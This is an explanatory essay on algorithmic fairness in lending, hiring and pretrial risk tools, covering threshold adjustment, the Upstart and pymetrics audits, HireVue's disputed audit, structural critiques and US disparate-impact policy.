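minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) subject to |SR_θ(a) − SR_θ(b)| ≤ ε.

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for person i, yᵢ is the actual outcome, ℓ measures how wrong the prediction was, and SR_θ is a group's selection rate. The developer chooses ε, the largest gap to allow. Instead of a hard limit, the developer can add a penalty, λ × |SR_θ(a) − SR_θ(b)|, to the average error. A larger λ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. The constraint could equally apply to error rates.

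Without retraining the model, a developer can change the score at which people receive the favourable outcome, often setting a different threshold for each group. This also works on a system bought from someone else.

**Changing the target.** Sometimes a model accurately predicts the wrong thing. The health-risk algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how sick they were, and the disparity in US tax audits depended on what the agency was trying to recover. Adjusting a threshold would hide this kind of mistake without correcting it. Emily Black and colleagues, in a 2023 paper reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, therefore urge developers to find the source of a disparity before choosing a remedy. They found that researchers had concentrated on the modelling stage and paid less attention to how developers define the problem. Finding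 the source is also hard. Graduate students who already knew machine learning still struggled to do it after a lecture full of examples.

### What a threshold change does

Suppose a lender has 300 applicants, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. Its model estimates each person's probability of repaying, and the scores are calibrated.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
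|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 30 | 6 |

If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts 70% of group A and 40% of group B. It can equalise the rates by approving group B applicants who score 0.4. If it can't afford more than 180 loans, equalising the rates means approving 60% of each group and turning away 20 people from group A who scored 0.6.

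| | One threshold | Lower threshold for B | Equal rates, 180 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| Loans to group B | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loans not repaid | 52 | 70 | 56 |
| Correct predictions | 70% | 68% | 67% |

With the lower threshold, 30 more people in group B get loans and nobody in group A loses one. Twelve of the 30 repay. The other 18 default, which costs the lender money and may leave those borrowers worse off than if they had been refused. If the number of loans is fixed, 20 people in group A lose loans that 12 of them would have repaid, and 20 people in group B get loans that eight of them repay.

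Accuracy falls by only two or three points because the change affects people near the threshold, whose predictions were already uncertain. But accuracy gives equal weight to a default and a wrongly refused loan, and a lender probably would not.

Researchers disagree about which method best combines accuracy and fairness. Ferrara's thesis favours constraints during training, because the model can pursue both aims at once. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared methods using thousands of model evaluations on several datasets. They found that taking the most accurate model and adjusting its outputs afterwards did at least as well as every other method they could evaluate. They argue that earlier comparisons went wrong by starting from different underlying models or by holding some methods to a looser fairness standard than others. Hardt helped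 invent the threshold method, so he has a stake in the result, but the comparison is broad and addresses specific errors in the earlier work. The comparison covers only data in tables, such as census or credit records. Adjusting thresholds by group also requires the decision-maker to know each applicant's group and treat people differently because of it, which US law often forbids.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

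Developers can avoid separate thresholds by building many models and choosing among them. Two models can be about equally accurate and still reject different people. For example, years in a job and years at an address may both indicate that a borrower is reliable, so a model could use either. If one group moves house more often, the model that uses addresses will reject more of its members. Developers look for such differences systematically when they search for a less discriminatory alternative.

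The most detailed public account of a search comes from Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what rate. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education penalised people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

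Upstart's treatment of colleges is an example of repairing a variable before training. The company stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores before testing began, and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If a college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treated it as 10% above the average for all colleges.

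Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact. To test for disparate treatment, the monitor checked whether any variable stood in for a protected trait. Some variables strongly predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older. When the monitor retrained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, these variables still helped predict repayment, so they did more than reveal age. The method could not rule out stand-ins that the model built internally by combining variables.

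To test for disparate impact, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a reference group, such as white applicants, and investigated any ratio below 0.9, a stricter threshold than the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.9. The monitor then tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and many model settings, and measured the accuracy and disparity of each resulting model. It would not recommend a model that performed meaningfully worse or created a significant new disparity for another group.

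Two of the alternatives show the trade-off. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, on which higher is worse.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.9 or above |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

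Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, while its partners would have taken the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 2 predicted default essentially as well as the existing model, and did worse only when the test included early repayment. The monitor considered it a viable alternative, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so neither alternative went into use.

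### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model. A model's error score varies with the data used to test it. The monitor estimated this variation for Upstart's existing model at about 10 points, or closer to 5 with the larger number of test rounds that Upstart used. It proposed that Upstart accept any alternative whose average score fell within this range, since Upstart already accepted that much variation in its existing model.

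Upstart compared the two models on the same data. Suppose the existing model scores 100, 110 and 120 on three test sets, where lower is better, and the alternative scores 104, 114 and 124. The monitor would see two overlapping ranges, while Upstart would see that the alternative is four points worse on every set. Upstart argued that it depends on money from banks and investors who care a great deal about small differences in accuracy.

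Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it can't establish whether the loss matters. To test that, the monitor trained two simpler models on older loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously because it had used some later data to build the fairer model. The monitor's proposed range is also an odd measure of business harm, since its width depends partly on how many tests someone runs.

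Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when an approval ratio falls below 0.9. But it rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy. The monitor replied that if an alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, a company will rarely if ever adopt one, because developers have already tuned the existing model for accuracy. It also noted that some lenders tolerate larger losses of accuracy than it had proposed.

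When it announced the end of the monitorship, Upstart said the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities in approval. The monitor did not verify that claim. The case supports the engineers' belief that a search can find fairer models, but also suggests that getting a company to use one may be harder than finding it.

### How pymetrics constrained its hiring models

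pymetrics, a hiring software company that another firm acquired in 2022, built fairness tests into its ordinary production process. In a marketing paper, pymetrics (2023) argued that, unlike biased people, "at least the AI can be corrected", and compared an audit to the safety tests on a new car.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company made a model for each job:

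1. The employer chose a group of its best workers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, who played 12 online games. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the games measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, to resemble the people likely to apply.
3. It trained a model to tell the two groups apart by how they played. The model did not use race or sex.
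4. It tested the model on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who had volunteered their race and sex. The set contained equal proportions of each group.
5. It searched for the combination of game measurements that predicted best with the least bias. To be deployed, a model needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for both race and sex.

The ratio depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. pymetrics typically recommended applicants above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th, so it tested the final model at both cutoffs. If no model passed, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider its choice of workers, or abandon the attempt. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote company documents that required staff to choose the least biased model when several were equally valid.

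The two Wilson papers come from an audit that pymetrics funded through a grant to Northeastern University, and four pymetrics employees co-wrote the first paper. The auditors received the money before they delivered their findings and kept the right to publish bad results. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They also tried to get a biased model past the tests by feeding in manipulated data, but failed. But nothing in the software prevented an employee from uploading an untested model, and the company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

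The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women, and they did not test whether the games predict good work. The training method gives some reason to question whether they do, because the model learned to recognise people who play like an employer's chosen workers, not to distinguish those workers from less successful colleagues. Passing the test showed only that the model treated different groups of pymetrics' volunteers similarly. Applicants for a particular job may differ from those volunteers, and Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in some of the models in use.

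### Using protected traits in training

One objection to fairness interventions is that they may be illegal. Relman Colfax explains that lenders generally commit disparate treatment if they use a protected trait, or a close stand-in for one, as a variable in a credit model. The monitor therefore avoided methods that might raise this problem, such as separate models for different groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues think that ignoring race can make discrimination worse. They give the example of a college that asks applicants for letters from their teachers. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students, those students will do better at college than their letters suggest. A model can learn to correct for this only if its data include each applicant's race. Kleinberg and colleagues would let models use race as long as regulators scrutinise the choices of the people who build the models,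 but they acknowledge that anti-discrimination law often aims to prevent decision-makers from considering race at all.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by keeping protected traits out of the model and using them only to compare finished versions, as pymetrics and the Upstart monitor did. Black and colleagues recommend this approach but criticise the monitor's search as slow and too narrow. They suggest that examining the whole development process might have found a better model sooner. Upstart has since reported using adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and sends back corrections during training. This uses information about groups to train the model, even if the finished version never receives an applicant's race.

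The US government's retreat from disparate impact may also leave some companies with less reason to search for alternatives.

### Missing demographic data

All these methods require data on which group each person belongs to, which many organisations don't have. The Upstart monitor had to estimate applicants' race, and it left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. Employers may refuse to share such data about their staff because of concerns about privacy and consent.

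pymetrics partly solved this by asking players to volunteer their details, so that it needed demographic data only for testing and not for training. It told its auditors that more than 75% of players answered. But employers could forbid the question, and Bommasani and colleagues found that race was missing for about 60% of applicants. A company can still test a model on volunteers before using it, but it will struggle to check what happens to everyone else afterwards.

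Upstart also lacked some data on outcomes, because it could train its model only on people who had received loans. If an earlier model had wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, the data contained no record of the mistake, and both the existing model and any alternative could repeat it.

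## The case that bias audits miss the injustice

A company with complete data on its applicants could still build a system that treats every group alike but wrongs all of them. Structural critics argue that bias audits draw attention away from this possibility, because an audit compares groups within a system without examining whether the system itself is just. They disagree about the remedy. Some would rebuild the institutions that use the software, some would design software to favour groups harmed in the past, and some would abolish certain systems.

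### Equal treatment by an unjust system

Narayanan (2025) makes this argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Barocas and Hardt, and calls the work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". One of his main examples is COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and researchers have argued about that gap ever since. Narayanan argues that even without the gap, courts that jail people before trial because of a risk score would still be locking them up for crimes they might never commit.

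People can object to jailing defendants based on risk scores on several grounds. A defendant may have been treated worse than other defendants. The state may owe every defendant an explanation of the score and a chance to contest it, but provide neither to anyone. Jailing people can also harm the neighbourhoods they come from. A bias audit addresses only the objection about unequal treatment. Narayanan argues that the comparison between groups has crowded out the question of whether detention based on risk is wrong, though he doesn't try to settle it.

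He considers it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because he thinks fairness is a property of the whole arrangement that produces a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people it judges.

Narayanan applies the same reasoning to hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which scores video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool this arbitrary could still pass a bias audit, since even a random number generator would select every group at about the same rate. Applicants would still have to perform for a machine, which Narayanan finds demeaning. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid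 jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Fairness formulas usually compare people within a single system, so they miss that difference.

If employers were already bad at choosing staff, hiring software hides the problem and a fairness fix only adjusts the software. Narayanan calls this "a bandage for a bandage". He thinks the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm, and he can name only a few successes. In one, British police changed a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. This is an expert's impression, not a systematic count. He also concedes that the fixes would not have happened without public scrutiny.

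### Abstraction errors

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had already made a similar argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Programmers learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore whatever lies outside it. Researchers who define fairness by a model's inputs and outputs therefore leave out the people who act on its results. Selbst and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several traps it leads to.

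In the framing trap, a designer models only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a risk tool recommends jail for 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants. Judges jail all 300 of those Black defendants but release 100 of the 300 white defendants. The court then jails Black defendants one and a half times as often as white defendants, even though the tool treats the groups equally.

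Human decisions also produced a racial gap in Kentucky, one that an audit of the risk scores alone would have missed. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson, who found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when the state introduced risk assessment. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

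Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool, or a definition of fairness, into a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers value reusable code, and one well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" that fits around any model. Selbst and colleagues doubt that even two court districts can always share a tool.

The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same person for another reason. The outcome is the same, so a formula based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. People also keep arguing about what counts as discrimination, and a designer who writes one answer into code takes a side without a public process. Ben Green's "substantive" approach to fairness starts from a similar complaint.

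These are good reasons to widen audits, but weaker reasons to abandon them. An auditor can record how judges in each county use the scores, as Stevenson did. The researchers who studied US tax audits measured which taxpayers the agency actually examined, so their results reflected how its staff used the software's advice. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to broaden their work in this way, and consider most technical papers on fairness "excellent on their own terms".

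### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic reparation*, reject neutral treatment as a goal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Getting Beyond Minimizing Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, they argue that researchers who try to make algorithms fair assume that society rewards merit and that unfairness comes from human prejudice and faulty statistics. Davis, Williams and Yang instead assume that "discrimination is entrenched" and compounds for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. If so, a model free of prejudice and statistical error will still pass on the effects of earlier discrimination.

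They conclude that designers should use algorithms to undo those effects by favouring groups harmed in the past, and should eliminate systems where necessary. A lender trying to be fair in the usual sense might look for a model that narrows the gap in approvals at little cost, while one pursuing reparation might start with the neighbourhoods that banks once redlined and offer cheaper credit to families who lost out, even at a substantial loss.

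It is less clear who should receive reparation and in what form. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, applies the idea to housing and notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. A housing programme meant to redress particular wrongs might favour the descendants of people who were refused mortgages, while one meant to build a more just society might favour anyone who is badly housed now.

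Davis and Williams (2026) restate the case at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*, arguing that fairness efforts have failed and that the harms persist. Persistent harm suggests that those efforts were not enough, but it doesn't show that reparation would do better.

Reparation would also meet legal and political resistance. In the United States, favouring people by race risks a claim of disparate treatment. Narayanan recalls a 2017 warning from Barocas that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would provoke opposition once people noticed. Supporters of reparation state their aim openly, but Narayanan points out that redistribution is broadly unpopular with the American public, and thinks advocates have neglected persuading people.

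### Refusing or abolishing a system

Abolitionists object to the purpose of some systems, so they don't want those systems made fairer. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) write that Nabil Hassein was, to their knowledge, the first person to make this point publicly about face recognition. In 2017 Hassein distinguished between making the software equally accurate for every race and stopping the police from using it for surveillance. Like the Algorithmic Justice League, Hassein saw that greater accuracy could make the surveillance worse.

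The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues more broadly in *Race After Technology* (2019) that software can reproduce racial hierarchy while appearing neutral, and calls for abolition as well as repair. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, campaigned for the police department to abolish its predictive policing programmes rather than correct them. These programmes use software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The department dropped one programme in 2019 and, citing cost, dropped another, PredPol, in 2020.

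Abolitionists have a tactical reason to avoid complaints about accuracy. Abebe and colleagues cite Kevin Haggerty, who studied campaigns against CCTV. Opponents had argued that the cameras didn't work, which encouraged the authorities to look for better ones. An argument for abolition therefore has to hold even if the system works perfectly. Representatives of welfare claimants in Amsterdam objected in this way to a fraud model that the city was trying to make fair.

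### HireVue and audit-washing

Critics also worry about audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look fair or lawful. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing because the company "can claim credit without doing the work". One of the best-known cases is ORCAA's audit for the hiring software company HireVue.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the consultancy's examination, in April and May 2020, of HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Candidates answered questions on a webcam and played games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In this scenario, the employer interviewed the highest scorers, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest.

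ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neurodivergent candidates. It then ranked their concerns and reviewed HireVue's documents. The audit excluded custom assessments, which predict results such as a candidate's future sales. ORCAA considered whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers did the job better. It also took HireVue's word about which fixes the company had made.

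On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that the audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted ORCAA accurately, but it also called the product "a representative use case", while ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

Alex Engler concludes in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that HireVue misrepresented the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, accused HireVue of "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

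HireVue rejects the criticism. Its chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to study a single case, that the company had not limited the auditors' access, and that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, HireVue's chief executive denied mischaracterising the results, and ORCAA's chief strategist suggested that the lack of legal standards had contributed to the problem. Although these replies explain why the audit was narrow, they don't justify calling the case representative when the auditor had declined to do so.

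In the same announcement, HireVue said it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. ORCAA recorded this change as already under way, so the audit didn't cause it. EPIC (2021), a privacy group, had complained to the FTC about HireVue's facial analysis a year before the announcement, and HireVue's chief executive told VentureBeat that the decision followed bad press and an internal review.

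The audit prompted at least one other change. HireVue's software passed about 5% of video answers to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers automatically, which closed the gap in referral rates. But ORCAA doesn't report whether those candidates then did better or worse. Human reviewers might have given them higher scores than the software did, so this is the kind of fix that structural critics distrust.

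HireVue also published the results of another outside review, which examined the science behind its assessments. The reviewer, Richard Landers, spent 18 hours in meetings, read nearly 1,000 pages of documents and concluded that the company generally met or exceeded industry standards. The review partly addresses Narayanan's complaint that vendors never let outsiders examine whether their products work. A stronger test would compare candidates' scores with their later job performance.

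A thorough and critical audit can also achieve little. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, which Laura Murphy led with Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. In their final report, in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and the auditors had no power to enforce them.

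### Who does the work and who gains

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that laws centred on audits put the burden of finding harm on those with the fewest resources. Researchers and affected communities have to gather the evidence, while companies control the data and who sees it. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommend involving the people most likely to be harmed. AI Now warns that this can add to their burden without giving them any control over the outcome.

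AI Now also argues that audits entrench the power of large companies, which can afford them and help decide what they include. Microsoft, Google and IBM have released their own auditing tools or frameworks, and the US Chamber of Commerce has backed voluntary standards while opposing prescriptive rules. Internal teams are also easy to cut. Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. AI Now would put more weight on firm bans and on inspections by regulators for breaches of a defined standard.

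Industry support is only weak evidence that audits do little to constrain companies, because a company may also support audits it expects to pass. The two sides are also closer than they seem. AI Now accepts that Gender Shades and other independent audits were pivotal for campaigners, while Raji and colleagues also want auditors to ask narrow legal questions and want a regulator or central fund to pay them. They differ mainly over whether audits should be the centre of policy.

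*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 blog post from the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that audits can also protect unjust systems. According to the post, auditors choose measures that their clients are likely to pass, and those measures ignore the system's social setting. Once the system passes, managers cite the audit if anyone sues, and regulators see less reason to investigate. The post proposes that auditors check whether people can understand and challenge a decision, obtain a remedy, and have a say in whether to use the system at all.

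The argument is plausible, but its case studies are shaky. According to the post, Amazon kept using its biased recruiting tool for other purposes, but Brookings reports that Amazon shut it down. The post also doesn't compare what happened to audited and unaudited systems.

### Measurement in support of wider reform

Abebe and colleagues accept much of the structural critique and reject the idea that technology can solve injustice. They still see several ways for computer scientists to support deeper change.

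One use of a bias audit is to diagnose a problem. Microsoft and IBM improved their products after Gender Shades, and the research and campaigning that followed helped persuade several US cities to ban police use of face recognition. The same measurements therefore supported both improving the products and banning police from using them, which is a good reason to doubt that audits always get in the way of larger reforms. The risk is that developers start treating a diagnostic measure as a target, as some have with the four-fifths rule.

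Computer scientists can also make an institution's goals explicit. A court can speak vaguely about risk, but a developer has to choose what to predict, and campaigners can challenge that choice once it is written down. For example, some pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, which many people do because they lack transport or mistake the time, but bail law is concerned with people who would flee or commit violence. In practice, though, developers often choose to predict whatever they have data on.

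Experts can also show that a tool can't work as intended. A US immigration agency once planned to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. Computing researchers objected that no method could reliably measure this, and the agency later abandoned the plan.

Finally, a story about software can draw attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes a Los Angeles system that ranks homeless people for scarce housing, but the book is mainly about poverty. A ranking system may distribute beds better and also reveal that a city needs more of them. Readers may still blame the software and overlook the housing shortage.

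These examples show that measurement can contribute to wider reform, but they don't show how often it does. Abebe and colleagues quote Benjamin's warning that data "do not speak for themselves".

### What replaces an abolished tool

Another reply to abolitionists is that removing a tool usually leaves the earlier human process in place. In 2020 California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment, so release could still depend on how much money a defendant had. Brookings cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. An employer that drops a biased model and returns to biased managers may help nobody, and will probably leave investigators with fewer records.

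But there are sometimes alternatives to both the algorithm and the old way of deciding. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose it. If they are right, courts should release more people instead of looking for a better way to rank them. Narayanan also cites Juan Carlos Perdomo, who shows that under some conditions a welfare programme does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most.

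### Which arguments can be tested

Some of these arguments rest on moral premises that no experiment could refute, such as the belief that the state should not jail people for predicted crimes or that society owes repair to groups it has harmed. Others rest on factual claims that researchers could test.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Staff change how a tool affects different groups | Compare its recommendations with the final decisions |
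| Hiring tools pass bias audits without predicting performance | Compare applicants' scores with their later work, including some low scorers hired anyway |
| A clean audit reduces later scrutiny | Follow complaints and investigations at similar organisations with and without audits |
| Audits burden affected communities | Record who does the work, who pays and what changes |
| Reparative design helps harmed groups more than conventional fairness fixes | Try both and measure what happens to those groups |

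The Kentucky study supports the claim about staff. There is much less evidence on whether clean audits reduce scrutiny, and HireVue's announcement seems to have brought the company more scrutiny. Narayanan acknowledges that it is hard to test the broader claim that small improvements delay deeper reform, because nobody can observe the reforms that would otherwise have happened.

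## The case against judging systems by group outcomes

Structural critics think group comparisons leave out too much, while other critics think the comparisons can do damage. Some statisticians argue that requiring a system to have equal error rates or selection rates across groups can hurt the groups the rule is meant to protect. Lawyers in the second Trump administration argue that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes pushes them to hire by race. These two arguments often appear together in public debate, but they rest on different grounds. The statisticians would sometimes let a model use a person's race or sex, which the administration's lawyers believe the law forbids.

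### Why accurate scores give unequal error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues make the statistical argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). Jailing someone who would have done no harm takes away their liberty for nothing, while releasing someone dangerous puts others at risk. They argue that if each of these mistakes is equally bad whatever group the defendant belongs to, the court should detain everyone above a single level of risk, because any other rule would release some people while jailing others who are less dangerous.

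But a single threshold produces unequal false positive rates whenever risk is spread differently across groups, even if every score is accurate. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and each defendant receives a calibrated score of either 0.6 or 0.2.

| Score | Group A: defendants | Group A: would reoffend | Group B: defendants | Group B: would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
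| 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 800 | 160 |

The court detains everyone who scores above 0.3. In group A, 600 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 200 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, it detains 80 of the 720 people who would not reoffend, or 11%. Someone who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be detained in group A as in group B, although the court applies the same rule to everyone and 60% of the people it detains in each group would have reoffended. The false negative rate is higher in group B, at 57% compared with 25% in group A.

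The general formula shows where the gap comes from. If n_a(r) is the number of people in group a with score r, and t is the threshold, then for calibrated scores

FPR(a) = Σ_{r>t} n_a(r)(1 − r) / Σ_r n_a(r)(1 − r).

The threshold and the meaning of each score are the same for both groups. Only the distribution of risk, n_a(r), differs. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The choice of threshold affects people at the margin, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people whose risk is not close to the threshold.

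The court could equalise the false positive rates by detaining 200 people from group B who scored 0.2, of whom 160 would not have reoffended. Or it could release about 333 of the 500 high scorers in group A, of whom about 200 would reoffend. Many of their victims would probably live in the same neighbourhoods, so some of the harm would fall on group A, much as a lower lending threshold can hurt borrowers who default.

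Another, perverse way to close the gap is to arrest more low-risk people from group A. Suppose the police arrest another 1,500 who each score 0.2, and the court releases them all. Group A now has 1,800 people who would not reoffend, and the court still detains 200 of them. Group A's false positive rate falls to 11% and matches group B's, even though everyone detained before is still in jail and 1,500 more people have been arrested.

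In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Goel and other colleagues had earlier estimated the effects of requiring equal rates across groups. They used records from Broward County, Florida, the source of the data in the COMPAS dispute, and compared rules that would detain the same number of defendants. Requiring equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants raised violent crime by an estimated 7% compared with a single risk threshold, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Requiring equal detention rates raised the figures to 9% and 17%. These simulations hold the number of people detained fixed, so a court willing to detain fewer people would face a different choice.

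### When unequal error rates are a warning

Calibration is not enough to make a system fair, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves stress. A lender could practise redlining and still have calibrated scores, by scoring people only by neighbourhood and ignoring everything that separates good borrowers from bad ones within each neighbourhood.

The same thing can happen in the court example. Of the 1,000 people in group A, 400 would reoffend, so a model that didn't distinguish between them could give everyone a score of 0.4 and remain calibrated. The court would then detain all 1,000, including the 500 whose risk was really 0.2, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 33% to 100%. A wide gap in error rates can therefore mean that a model uses too little information about one group. An auditor who finds such a gap has good reason to look for better data, but can't tell from the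 gap alone whether the model is the cause.

A more serious difficulty is that the records may be wrong. If the police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct, a score that accurately predicts arrests will overstate how dangerous those people are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Equalising error rates wouldn't solve it, because an auditor would calculate those rates from the same arrest records. The statistical argument is strongest where the outcome is well measured and everyone agrees on the purpose of the decision, and structural critics would dispute that pretrial detention meets either condition.

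Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to leaving out protected traits that improve a prediction. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal records. A score that ignores sex will overstate women's risk, and a court that relies on it will jail some women who are less dangerous than men it releases.

### The executive order

The legal argument concerns how the threat of a lawsuit affects employers. President Trump adopted it as federal policy on 23 April 2025 in Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order describes disparate impact as a nearly insurmountable presumption that unequal outcomes are discriminatory. This overstates the law, because an employer can win by showing that its practice is related to the job.

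The order made it federal policy to eliminate the doctrine as far as the law allows. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the order directed federal agencies to give claims based on the doctrine low priority. These agencies included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. The order also covered housing and credit, and directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state versions of the doctrine.

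A president can tell federal staff which cases to pursue but can't repeal a statute. Regulations are easier to change than statutes, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces.

### The Justice Department's opinion

Andrea Lucas, whom Trump appointed to chair the EEOC, asked the Justice Department in February 2026 whether the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on 9 June that they were not. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives the office's reasoning.

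The argument starts from the Supreme Court's statement that the Fourteenth Amendment "guarantees equal laws, not equal results". Title VII likewise forbids employers to act "because of" race or sex. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), however, the Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are neutral in form but discriminatory in operation. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with the work.

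The Office of Legal Counsel contends that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so employers are always at legal risk and can protect themselves by managing the racial balance of their staff. The office reasons that the government, which may not discriminate by race, also may not push employers to do so.

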